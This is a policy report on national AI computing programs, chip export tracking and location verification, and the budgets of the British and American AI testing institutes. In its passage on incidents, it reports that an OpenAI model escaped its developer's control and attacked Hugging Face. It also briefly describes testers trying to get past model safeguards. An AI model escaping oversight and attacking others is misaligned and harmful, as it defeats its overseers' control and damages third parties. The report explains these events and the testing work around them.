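The European Union's plan depends far more on private money. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed AI gigafactories, which are data centers large enough to train the biggest models. The Commission expected four or five interested groups and heard from 77, according to its vice-president, Henna Virkkunen. The EU's joint supercomputing organization, EuroHPC, opened the competition on July 30, 2026. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists minimum sizes of 75,000 AI chips for each of four medium sites and 100,000 for each of three large ones, or 600,000 altogether.

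Consortia of companies, sometimes with governments as members, will build and run the sites. The EU and 18 member states will jointly buy computing time from the consortia, which guarantees them an early public customer but leaves them with the construction risk. The EU will contribute at most €500 million to each medium site and €1 billion to each large one, or €5 billion in total, and national governments must match the EU's contribution.

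| Source of money | Planned amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, first phase | About €1 billion | Firm |
| EU, second phase | Up to €4 billion | Depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget |
| National governments | Up to €5 billion | About €3 billion pledged by the end of July |
| Private investors | At least €20 billion | Depends on bids |

The EU has firmly committed about 3% of the €30 billion reported in headlines. Nine member states pledged nothing, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, which draws on Politico's reporting. The Dutch government wrote in March that its budget had no room for the commitment. France, Denmark, Poland and Czechia each promised €100 million for a medium site.

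EuroHPC has had to postpone the deadline for bids several times. Bids were originally due on November 12. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on October 22 that none had arrived and that the deadline had moved to December 3. The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline means little, since bidders for large contracts usually wait until the end. The later extensions are more significant. In November EuroHPC gave bidders for the medium sites until February 4, 2027, so that governments could finish approving their budgets (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). It then gave bidders for the large sites until December 30 (El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*). So on December 5 the EU had no winning bids and no contracts.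 Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that she hoped projects could start within a year (Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*).

Companies are still interested in AI gigafactories. Telefónica and Santander have joined the Spanish and Catalan governments in one bid, and Telia and Nokia are planning another across Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia. Deutsche Telekom was considering a bid in November but remained wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

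The Commission says public money will cover about a third of the cost, but the public share may also be smaller than that. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, citing an investigation by the news site Reporter, says the third applies only to the chips, and that the companies must pay for buildings, network connections, staff and electricity. If chips made up 60% of a site's cost, public money would cover only a fifth of the total.

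The EU has smaller computers in operation. It is setting up 19 "AI factories" around public supercomputers, some of which are running, and its JUPITER machine in Germany was among the world's ten most powerful in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

### Chinese chips under export controls

China has a much more definite shortage because the United States has restricted sales to it of the most advanced AI chips, and of the equipment for making them, since October 2022. Unlike a British university, which is limited only by its budget, a Chinese university may be unable to buy the best Nvidia chips legally at any price.

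Local governments in China provide much of the help with AI computing. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) describes cities that issue vouchers covering 40% to 50% of a start-up's computing bill. Most start-ups, unlike large technology companies, could not stockpile chips before export controls tightened. State-run regional data centers also supply computing directly, and a national program called Eastern Data, Western Computing places data centers in western provinces, where energy is cheaper.

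Vouchers help companies share the chips China already has. The central government relies on investment to produce more. In May 2024, it and several state-owned banks set up the third phase of a national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the whole semiconductor industry. Davies and Vipra found that subsidies were shifting from chip design and manufacture toward equipment and materials. The shift targets the bottleneck, because a good design is of little use if no factory can get the machines to make it. Chinese officials have also focused more on software, since researchers used to Nvidia's tools need a reason to switch.

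The Chinese government has also used its purchasing power to support domestic chipmakers. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. This gave Huawei and other Chinese designers buyers they did not have to compete with Nvidia for. American export controls have a similar effect, at no cost to the Chinese government, because they keep Nvidia's best chips out of the Chinese market. Together, the directive and the controls give Chinese chipmakers a large group of customers willing to accept an expensive early product, as American chipmakers had in the Air Force and NASA in 1963.

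Users bear part of the burden. Chinese researchers who must use slower chips could lose time. Britain's weather forecasters did in the early 1960s, partly because their British-made computer was weak.

### Canada, India, Japan and South Korea

These four governments rely heavily on private companies to host AI chips, which are mostly Nvidia's. In its 2024 budget, Canada promised C$2 billion over five years for AI computing. It later divided this into up to C$1 billion for public supercomputing, C$700 million for commercial data centers and C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time. The first large award, up to C$240 million, went to Cohere, a Toronto company that develops AI models. Cohere planned to spend it on computing at a new Canadian data center run by CoreWeave, an American company. This arrangement keeps the data in Canada and supports a Canadian developer, but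 an American operator and an American chipmaker receive much of the money.

India subsidizes the rental of AI chips. Private companies offer them through a government portal, and the state pays part of the price. The government said in late 2025 that users could choose from more than 38,000 chips at an average of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. Davies and Vipra put the subsidies for buying chips at $600 million. People involved also told them that it was hard to decide who should qualify.

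Japan's economy ministry awarded up to ¥72.5 billion to five companies in April 2024, more than two-thirds of it to the cloud company Sakura Internet. Japanese law treats cloud computing as a critical product for economic security, and the ministry wanted domestic companies to supply more of it. South Korea's government bought about 13,000 Nvidia chips itself in 2025, then chose the Korean companies Naver, Kakao and NHN to run them. Later that year it announced plans to acquire up to 50,000. Both programs reduce dependence on foreign operators but increase purchases from a foreign chipmaker.

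### How much researchers get

Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, and every call for applications attracted more requests than it could satisfy, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. It is hard to tell from this demand how badly Britain needs a bigger computer, because time on Isambard-AI is free and people ask for more when they don't have to pay. The university, which runs the machine, does not give a rejection rate.

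Running every chip all year would provide about 47 million chip-hours. If 1,000 projects shared them equally, each would get about 47,000, enough to run five chips for a year. The largest projects can apply for 1.4 million chip-hours, enough to run 160 chips for a year.

Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. That is 37 times as many as Isambard-AI has. Most chips at both sites came from the same Nvidia generation, so the ratio roughly reflects their relative computing power. Seven hours on Colossus would provide as much computing time as the largest British award. The seven gigafactories, at their minimum sizes, would together have three times as many chips as Colossus, though their chips would be newer and faster.

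The gap matters a great deal for training a model that competes with the best American ones, but less for most research. People who design and run public programs told Davies and Vipra that most researchers and start-ups need small groups of chips, suitable software and people who can help them. A country that wants to support research could therefore do better with several machines of Isambard's size than with one gigafactory.

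There is little evidence on how long applicants wait for computing time. Applications for the biggest awards in the UK government's *AI Open Access call* closed on July 17, 2026, and projects could start on August 24 at the earliest. Successful applicants waited at least 38 days, not counting any wait for the call to open. Smaller projects can use quicker routes, which offer up to 10,000 or 20,000 chip-hours over three months. These delays can be serious for a start-up. According to Davies and Vipra, AI companies often want computing on demand rather than having to bid for time on a shared machine.

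### Idle chips and subsidies for Nvidia

Critics expect some of the gigafactories to go partly unused. Industry experts told Reporter that few European companies want to rent computing to train their own models. The rules also call for an equal split between training and running models, while the experts estimate that about 30% of demand is for training and 70% for running models. If a site with 100,000 chips were split equally and customers filled the half for running models, demand at that ratio would use only about 21,000 of the training chips and leave 29,000 idle. The operator could avoid this by moving chips between the two tasks, if the contract allows it. Isambard's popularity doesn't show that the gigafactories will fill up, because they need paying customers.

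Others worry more about who profits from the data centers than about whether they will be used. Davies and Vipra warn that vouchers may simply subsidize the large cloud companies that redeem them, and that public AI supercomputers can strengthen existing monopolies unless governments also help new suppliers. The EU signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories. If the public contribution covers only chips, most of it will go to American companies.

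Nvidia has encouraged governments to spend more on AI computing. An Nvidia vice president who also chaired an international task force on national computing plans co-wrote the Atlantic Council's *Computing to win*, an early argument for such plans. The essay surveyed 40 national AI strategies and found that they devoted an average of 269 words out of 23,202 to computing. Governments may have been neglecting computing, but the number of words in a strategy is not a measure of how many chips a country needs, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, has an interest in a high estimate.

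The strongest argument for national computing programs is that they give researchers access to machines they could not otherwise use. British universities could not have bought Isambard-AI's 5,400 Nvidia chips. Its users include people working on dementia, air pollution and languages such as Welsh and Cornish, which large AI companies have little commercial reason to prioritize. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it to study how attackers could corrupt a model's training data. Public access can also help small companies become suppliers. Doubleword, a start-up that used Isambard-AI to work on making models cheaper to run, won a £2 million government contract in December to do the same for public services, according to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*. A critic could say that the government gave a private company free computing and then became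 its customer. The value to taxpayers depends on whether the savings materialize.

Bargaining power is a weaker argument so far. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, argues that sovereignty does not require owning every part of the technology, only enough of it to have leverage over other countries. Arm, the chip designer based in Cambridge, may already provide some leverage because companies worldwide use its designs. Buying finished chips provides much less. Having machines from both Nvidia and AMD gives Britain an alternative if either company raises its prices or runs short, but neither could deliver if the US government blocked the export.

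## Checking where chips come from and where they go

Once the United States has approved the export of an AI chip, officials cannot reliably tell where the chip ends up. The Pentagon knows where its own chips are but often not where they have been, because many pass through foreign factories and dealers before they reach a weapon. It has paid for more than twenty years to reduce the risk this creates. For exported AI chips, Congress is close to making manufacturers do most of the tracking.

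### Chips for weapons

By the early 2000s, advanced chip manufacturing was moving to Asia, especially Taiwan, and the Pentagon bought only about 1% of the world's chips. A foreign factory could copy a secret design, alter it, or stop deliveries during a war. In 2004, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency signed a ten-year contract with IBM, worth up to $600 million, for access to its American factories. This began the Trusted Foundry program, a foundry being a factory that makes chips to other people's designs. The government paid about $60 million a year, far less than the $2.5 billion IBM had just spent on its newest factory. The Pentagon also accredited dozens of smaller suppliers for work such as packaging and testing, mostly with older technology.

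The program depended on IBM for its most advanced chips, but in 2014 IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip factories. GlobalFoundries belonged to a state investment fund in Abu Dhabi, so the Pentagon's main trusted supplier became foreign-owned. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced generation of chips, and the program could no longer supply anything comparable to a leading AI processor. The Pentagon still gave GlobalFoundries another ten-year contract in 2023, with a ceiling of $3.1 billion but only $17.3 million to start.

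A trusted factory is less necessary if the buyer can inspect the finished chip, but ordinary testing can easily miss deliberate tampering. Suppose somebody has added a few transistors that shut a chip down when it receives one particular 64-digit binary number. There are 2⁶⁴ such numbers, so a tester trying a billion a second could need 585 years to find the right one. DARPA's Trust in Integrated Circuits program, which began in 2007, therefore looked for ways to examine the circuit itself. An engineer can remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph each one and compare the pictures with the design. This destroys the chip, so engineers can check only a sample of the chips this way.

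Most fake chips are much cruder. Weapons stay in service long after chipmakers stop making their parts, so maintenance crews turn to independent dealers, some of whom sell old chips stripped from scrap and relabeled as new. A Senate investigation published in 2012 found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in the military supply chain, involving more than a million parts. In 2014 DARPA began a program called SHIELD to develop a tag a tenth of a millimeter wide, costing less than a cent, that could prove a chip's identity and show signs of tampering.

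The latest public money for this work is the Commerce Department's letter of intent with Obsidia, for up to $34 million. The department says the company will develop "non-invasive" systems that identify counterfeit and malicious components, so a buyer could still use a chip after checking it.

The government can also refuse to buy suspect chips. A 2022 law bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. Regulators proposed detailed rules in February 2026. The rules would require contractors to make a reasonable inquiry into their own supply chains, according to National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips*. This would get some of the checking done without a research budget, though contractors may pass the cost on through higher prices.

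### Smuggled AI chips

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research center, says the diversion of restricted AI chips to China is indisputable but its volume is unknown. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on December 1, 2026, that some of the company's chips had ended up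 in China. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to catch the smugglers. This is hard partly because a sale to, say, a Malaysian data center can be legal, and the crime happens later. Investigators have hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered risky, a tactic that Reuters uncovered and Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) discusses. But they have to choose the right shipment, and the device is useful only until somebody finds it.

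BIS is small for this job. The chips in the March case alone were worth many times its annual budget:

| Fiscal year | Stage | BIS budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Enacted | $191 million |
| 2026 | Enacted | $235 million |
| 2027 | President's request | $450 million |
| 2027 | House bill | $450 million |
| 2027 | Senate draft | $414 million |

The 2025 figure follows from Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025), and the 2026 and House figures from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The Senate amount is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026). Congress increased BIS's budget by 23% for 2026, after BIS had requested a 59% increase.

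Most of BIS's proposed increase for 2027 is for enforcement. In the testimony *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS head Kessler (2026) asked Congress to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 positions to 669. The number of enforcement officials stationed abroad would rise from 25 to 65. Both parties seem willing to pay for much of this, but BIS did not have the money in early December because the stopgap law was holding agencies at roughly their 2026 levels, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reported that Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap until February or March.

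Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, more than its whole budget. But large companies that were easy to find paid the three big settlements that Kessler listed, which involved chipmaking equipment, design software and automotive electronics. A smuggler who sets up a company in Singapore and closes it a few months later will be much harder to fine, so Lutnick's argument is weakest for smuggling, the crime that worries Congress most.

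### Measuring distance by time

Location verification would let BIS look for missing chips without sending an agent to every data center. The most promising version uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip could be. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

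If the round trip takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *vt*/2

because the signal had to go there and back. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows up to 100 kilometers of distance.

Suppose that a company says its chips are in Singapore, where there is a landmark. The southern Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fiber. If the reply arrives in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometers and cannot be in Hainan. A cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometers per second, because radio links through the air are nearly that fast:

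| Round-trip time | Maximum distance by fiber | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum | Could the chip be in Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 milliseconds | 400 km | 600 km | No |
| 15 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Not by fiber alone |
| 25 milliseconds | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | Yes |

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. Delay only enlarges the area where the chip could be, so it cannot make a chip in China pass for one in Singapore. But an honest owner with a slow network may fail the test and have to prove the chip's location by other means. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 think-tank paper that started much of the current discussion, describes the method as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

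CSET estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to rule out China for a chip in Singapore. The margin is smaller in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a reply would have to reach a landmark there in well under 2 milliseconds to rule China out.

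The test also proves only that something holding the chip's key is nearby. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that somebody with physical access might extract the key. A smuggler could then leave the key in a cheap computer in Singapore and ship the chip to China. Tee and Happel propose recognizing each chip by its small physical differences from other chips. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

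A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not reply. It may be in a warehouse, broken, or taken to China. A missing reply therefore gives BIS at most a reason to send an inspector, which is why CSET recommends combining timing checks with physical inspections. Even a successful reply shows only where the chip is at that moment, not who is using it, and finding out what it computes requires different methods.

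### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defense bill when Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on December 3, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act was not law in early December, because negotiators had not released the bill's final text and both chambers still had to pass it. Its chances are good, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

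The same package includes two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would pressure allies to restrict chipmaking equipment.

The Chip Security Act may not lead to signal timing. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House committee's version allowed about four kinds of checks, including on-site audits, and left the choice to the Commerce Department. The department would have up to a year to impose a requirement. Eastland similarly describes the final measure as calling for location tracking or inventory monitoring. CSET recommends flexibility at first, so that companies can test different methods before BIS chooses one.

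Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, rightly notes that the House text describes the audits as "periodic" but not random. An inspector can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 5% of a data center's chips are missing and the inspector looks for 60 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. But this assumes that the owner has no time to borrow replacements, which isn't true if the owner knows the date of the visit.

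### Nvidia and the cost of compliance

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could do the tracking, though never in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

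Then, on November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. The announcement came the day before Huang's testimony to Congress and after a month of scandal. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Huang had acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore accused of helping China get restricted chips. US officials suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset.

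Nvidia first described its Fleet Intelligence software as an optional service that helped data center operators find overheating or idle chips. Catching smugglers was not its main purpose. The software now covers more than 100,000 chips and uses communication delays, among other data, to assess whether they are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). xAI had twice that many chips at its Memphis data center in March 2025.

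TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software can cryptographically confirm the identity of Blackwell and newer chips but not of the older Hopper generation. Nvidia has not given a date for the requirement or a precise method for checking locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed a penalty for customers who refuse. Nvidia runs the service itself and earns money from the customers it would have to report. To avoid this conflict of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmarks.

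The Chip Security Act would place the main duty on companies. They would have to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspected diversion, which could raise Nvidia's costs, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The costs of timing are probably modest. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Spread over a million exported chips, that would be less than a dollar per chip, compared with a value of about $37,500 per chip in the Russian case. CSET expects the cost to be manageable but not trivial, and its plan would also require inspectors.

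Nvidia has little commercial reason to pay even a small amount for tracking, because it earns the same from a chip wherever the chip ends up. But the government does not have to subsidize tracking, because it can refuse to allow exports of chips without it. The Pentagon never had such power over chip factories. As a minor customer, it could not order IBM to keep making advanced chips in New York, so it had to offer money. This difference helps explain why the research budget for tracking is small. Taxpayers will still have to pay for investigating alerts, and a system that produces thousands of them will be of little use to an agency with 25 enforcement officials abroad.

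### Backdoors, privacy and remote use

Nvidia's slogan against the tracking requirements was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch would let somebody disable a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defense of the bill, replies that the bill forbids such features. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring them, so a chipmaker could still add a kill switch voluntarily. A better reply is that timing a chip's responses doesn't require a kill switch. The chip has to answer a message, which it can do with security features it already has, and the exchange gives the landmark no control over the chip. Nvidia's software cannot disable chips either, according to TechSpot.

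China has raised the same fear. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A year later Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip measures to the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has an interest in keeping chips hard to trace, but other foreign buyers may also be reluctant to install equipment that reports to Washington, and Huawei would be glad to sell them an alternative.

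The privacy objection is stronger against Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software than against timing. Timing from a landmark locates a chip to within 20 miles at best. Fleet Intelligence can also record how busy each chip is and how much power it uses, which might tell an outsider a good deal about a company's business. The Center for AI Safety argues that AI chips already transmit such data, so reporting a location adds little. That argument may reassure an American cloud company, but it is unlikely to reassure a foreign government worried about surveillance. A law that specified timing alone would let the United States collect less data.

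Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location reveals little without context. A chip in Singapore would pass a location check whether it served an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Supporters can fairly reply that the bill targets smuggling and that renting chips is a separate problem. But that problem is growing, because a Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia without moving them. For this reason, the Commerce Department announced limits on shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on November 17. Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could have a "material impact" on its business.

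## Government institutes that test AI models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test AI models to try to find out what they can do, which officials cannot learn just from knowing where the chips used to train them are. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The two institutes test many of the same American models, but Britain has budgeted about eight times as much for AISI as Congress gives CAISI.

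### What testers do and what they lack

A capability test checks whether a model can do something that would be dangerous if misused. To measure hacking ability, testers might build a copy of a company's network with known flaws, hide a file in it and count how often the model reaches the file. For biology, they might ask the model about problems that come up when growing a pathogen and have specialists grade the answers. Testers also try to get around a model's safeguards by persuading it to help with something it should refuse.

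If a trick gets past a model's safeguards once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes *n* attempts will see it work at least once with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10% for 100 attempts and 95% for 3,000. A short test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe for millions of people to use.

Few people can design good tests, and AI companies pay them much more than governments do. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI needed money to bring in such people for "tours of duty," according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Testers also need access to models before release, while there is still time to fix them. Neither institute can demand this access, so both depend on voluntary agreements with companies.

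The institutes are also short of secure computing. A model that is good at hacking should stay on machines cut off from the internet, and some questions about weapons are secret. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, renting 380 AI chips for a year would use up CAISI's whole appropriation. AISI can also use Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol.

Companies run similar tests and know their models better than any official does. But a company that finds a serious problem may lose sales by delaying a release, and it would bear only part of the damage if somebody used the model to attack a hospital. It also has little reason to tell the public how its model compares with a rival's. For fiscal year 2026, Congress directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI, as MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reported.

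Outside testers do find weaknesses in AI models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, because the companies decide what to include in these documents.

### Two budgets

| Year | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
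| 2023 | £100 million announced for its predecessor; AISI opens in November | Biden administration announces the institute |
| 2024 | Agrees to share research and tests with the American institute | $10 million |
| 2025 | £240 million allocated for 2026–2030 | $10 million |
| 2026 | About £60 million, with another £120 million announced | $10 million, plus about $5 million of a loan |
| 2027 | About £60 million, plus any of the extra £120 million | $28 million requested; up to $15 million in the House bill |

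The figure of £240 million for AISI comes from Brookes Bell's *UK Government Confirms £55bn Funding Boost for Science and Technology Research*, a summary of the research budgets Britain announced in October 2025. The British science department, DSIT (2025), says those budgets cover the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, so AISI gets an average of £60 million a year, or about $80 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. This is consistent with the Associated Press's estimate, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that CAISI gets one-eighth as much. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six to one because it also counts a $10 million federal loan that CAISI is spending over two years. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

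On October 24, 2026, the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give a period for this money, so the annual increase is unknown. It does specify three years for a smaller grant to a new AI Economics Institute. If ministers also spread the £120 million over three financial years, starting in April 2027, AISI would get an extra £40 million a year, for a total of about £100 million a year. Over five years, the increase would be £24 million a year.

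CAISI has had the same appropriation for three years, and the proposals to raise it differ by a factor of almost seven:

| Annual amount | Proposal | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $15 million | House spending bill for 2027 | Not law |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363, for 2027–2032 | Approved by the House Science Committee |
| $28 million | President's request for 2027 | Not law |
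| $100 million | Great American AI Act, for 2027–2029 | Draft published in June |

H.R. 9363 and the Great American AI Act would only authorize spending, but an authorization would matter to CAISI because no law has yet established it. H.R. 9363, which the committee approved unanimously on June 25, would establish CAISI in law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, or $120 million over six years, which is less than the roughly $160 million that Britain added for AISI in a single announcement.

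The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, calls $20 million insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's sources give a different reason, a House rule that prevents a bill from authorizing more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, currently $20 million. The explanations are compatible, since a sponsor who cannot raise the figure under the rule has good reason to say that it needs more work.

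Obernolte also co-wrote the Great American AI Act, which would authorize the full $100 million. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that in late November he still hoped to pass it before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Many Democrats oppose a provision in the draft that would stop states from regulating how companies develop the most advanced models.

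The House spending bill would let NIST spend up to $15 million on CAISI, a $5 million increase, but testing would get less than the full increase. In its report on the bill, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) tells NIST to use part of the money for grants on chip security and location verification. NIST could also spend less than $15 million on CAISI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists artificial intelligence among the research the committee wants NIST to support. Both bills are still only committee proposals.

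### Did incidents raise the budgets?

In 2026 AI models became good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to alarm both governments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that Anthropic's Mythos threw the US administration's hands-off policy into disarray. The Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable in June. Transformer reports that the confused response made some members of Congress more interested in a regular system for testing models.

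The clearest link between an incident and a request for money came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The next day Obernolte told Kratsios that this "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission" and that the center would need close to $100 million a year. He had already proposed the same amount in June, first in the draft act and then in his amendment, so the incident strengthened an existing request. Congress had still not provided the money in December.

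The smaller proposed increases also came before the Hugging Face attack. The House committee's report dates from early May. In June, NIST officials presented the president's plan to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million, by their count, to $28 million (Gates and Szakal 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). Their reasons were hacking, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and the goal of American dominance in AI. In April, the advocacy group ARI and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators for more money for NIST and CAISI, mainly to support innovation and keep America's technological lead (ARI 2026).

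The British Treasury probably planned AISI's extra £120 million before the website shutdowns of October 22, though it announced the money two days after them. Governments and companies shut down the websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, according to Paul in *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the announcement alongside the PHP flaws and the security incidents during companies' tests. But a finance ministry does not normally prepare a package of more than £600 million in two days, and the Treasury's release does not mention any specific incident. It refers more generally to cyber, biological and "emerging AI-enabled threats."

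Most of the package's money for dealing with software flaws went to programs outside AISI. The Treasury promised £70 million for a center that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, and £60 million to improve cyber defenses. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government had already used AI to find 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the public sector. These programs meet an operational need, because officials have systems to repair. The case for funding AISI is less immediate, because the Treasury wants it to study what new models can do and to develop technical standards.

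The incidents of 2026 cannot explain why Britain created AISI. The government promised £100 million for its predecessor in April 2023 and hosted an international summit on AI safety that November, years before a model attacked Hugging Face. The £240 million allocation, which makes up two-thirds of the £360 million in the two latest announcements, also came before the incidents. The incidents may help explain why ministers increased that four-year allocation by half after one year, although the Treasury does not say so.

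### Why the two institutes fared differently

Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. Britain did so in February, when ministers presented the work as part of protecting national security (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)), and the United States did so in June. Because both made this change, a turn from safety to security cannot explain why only one institute's budget grew.

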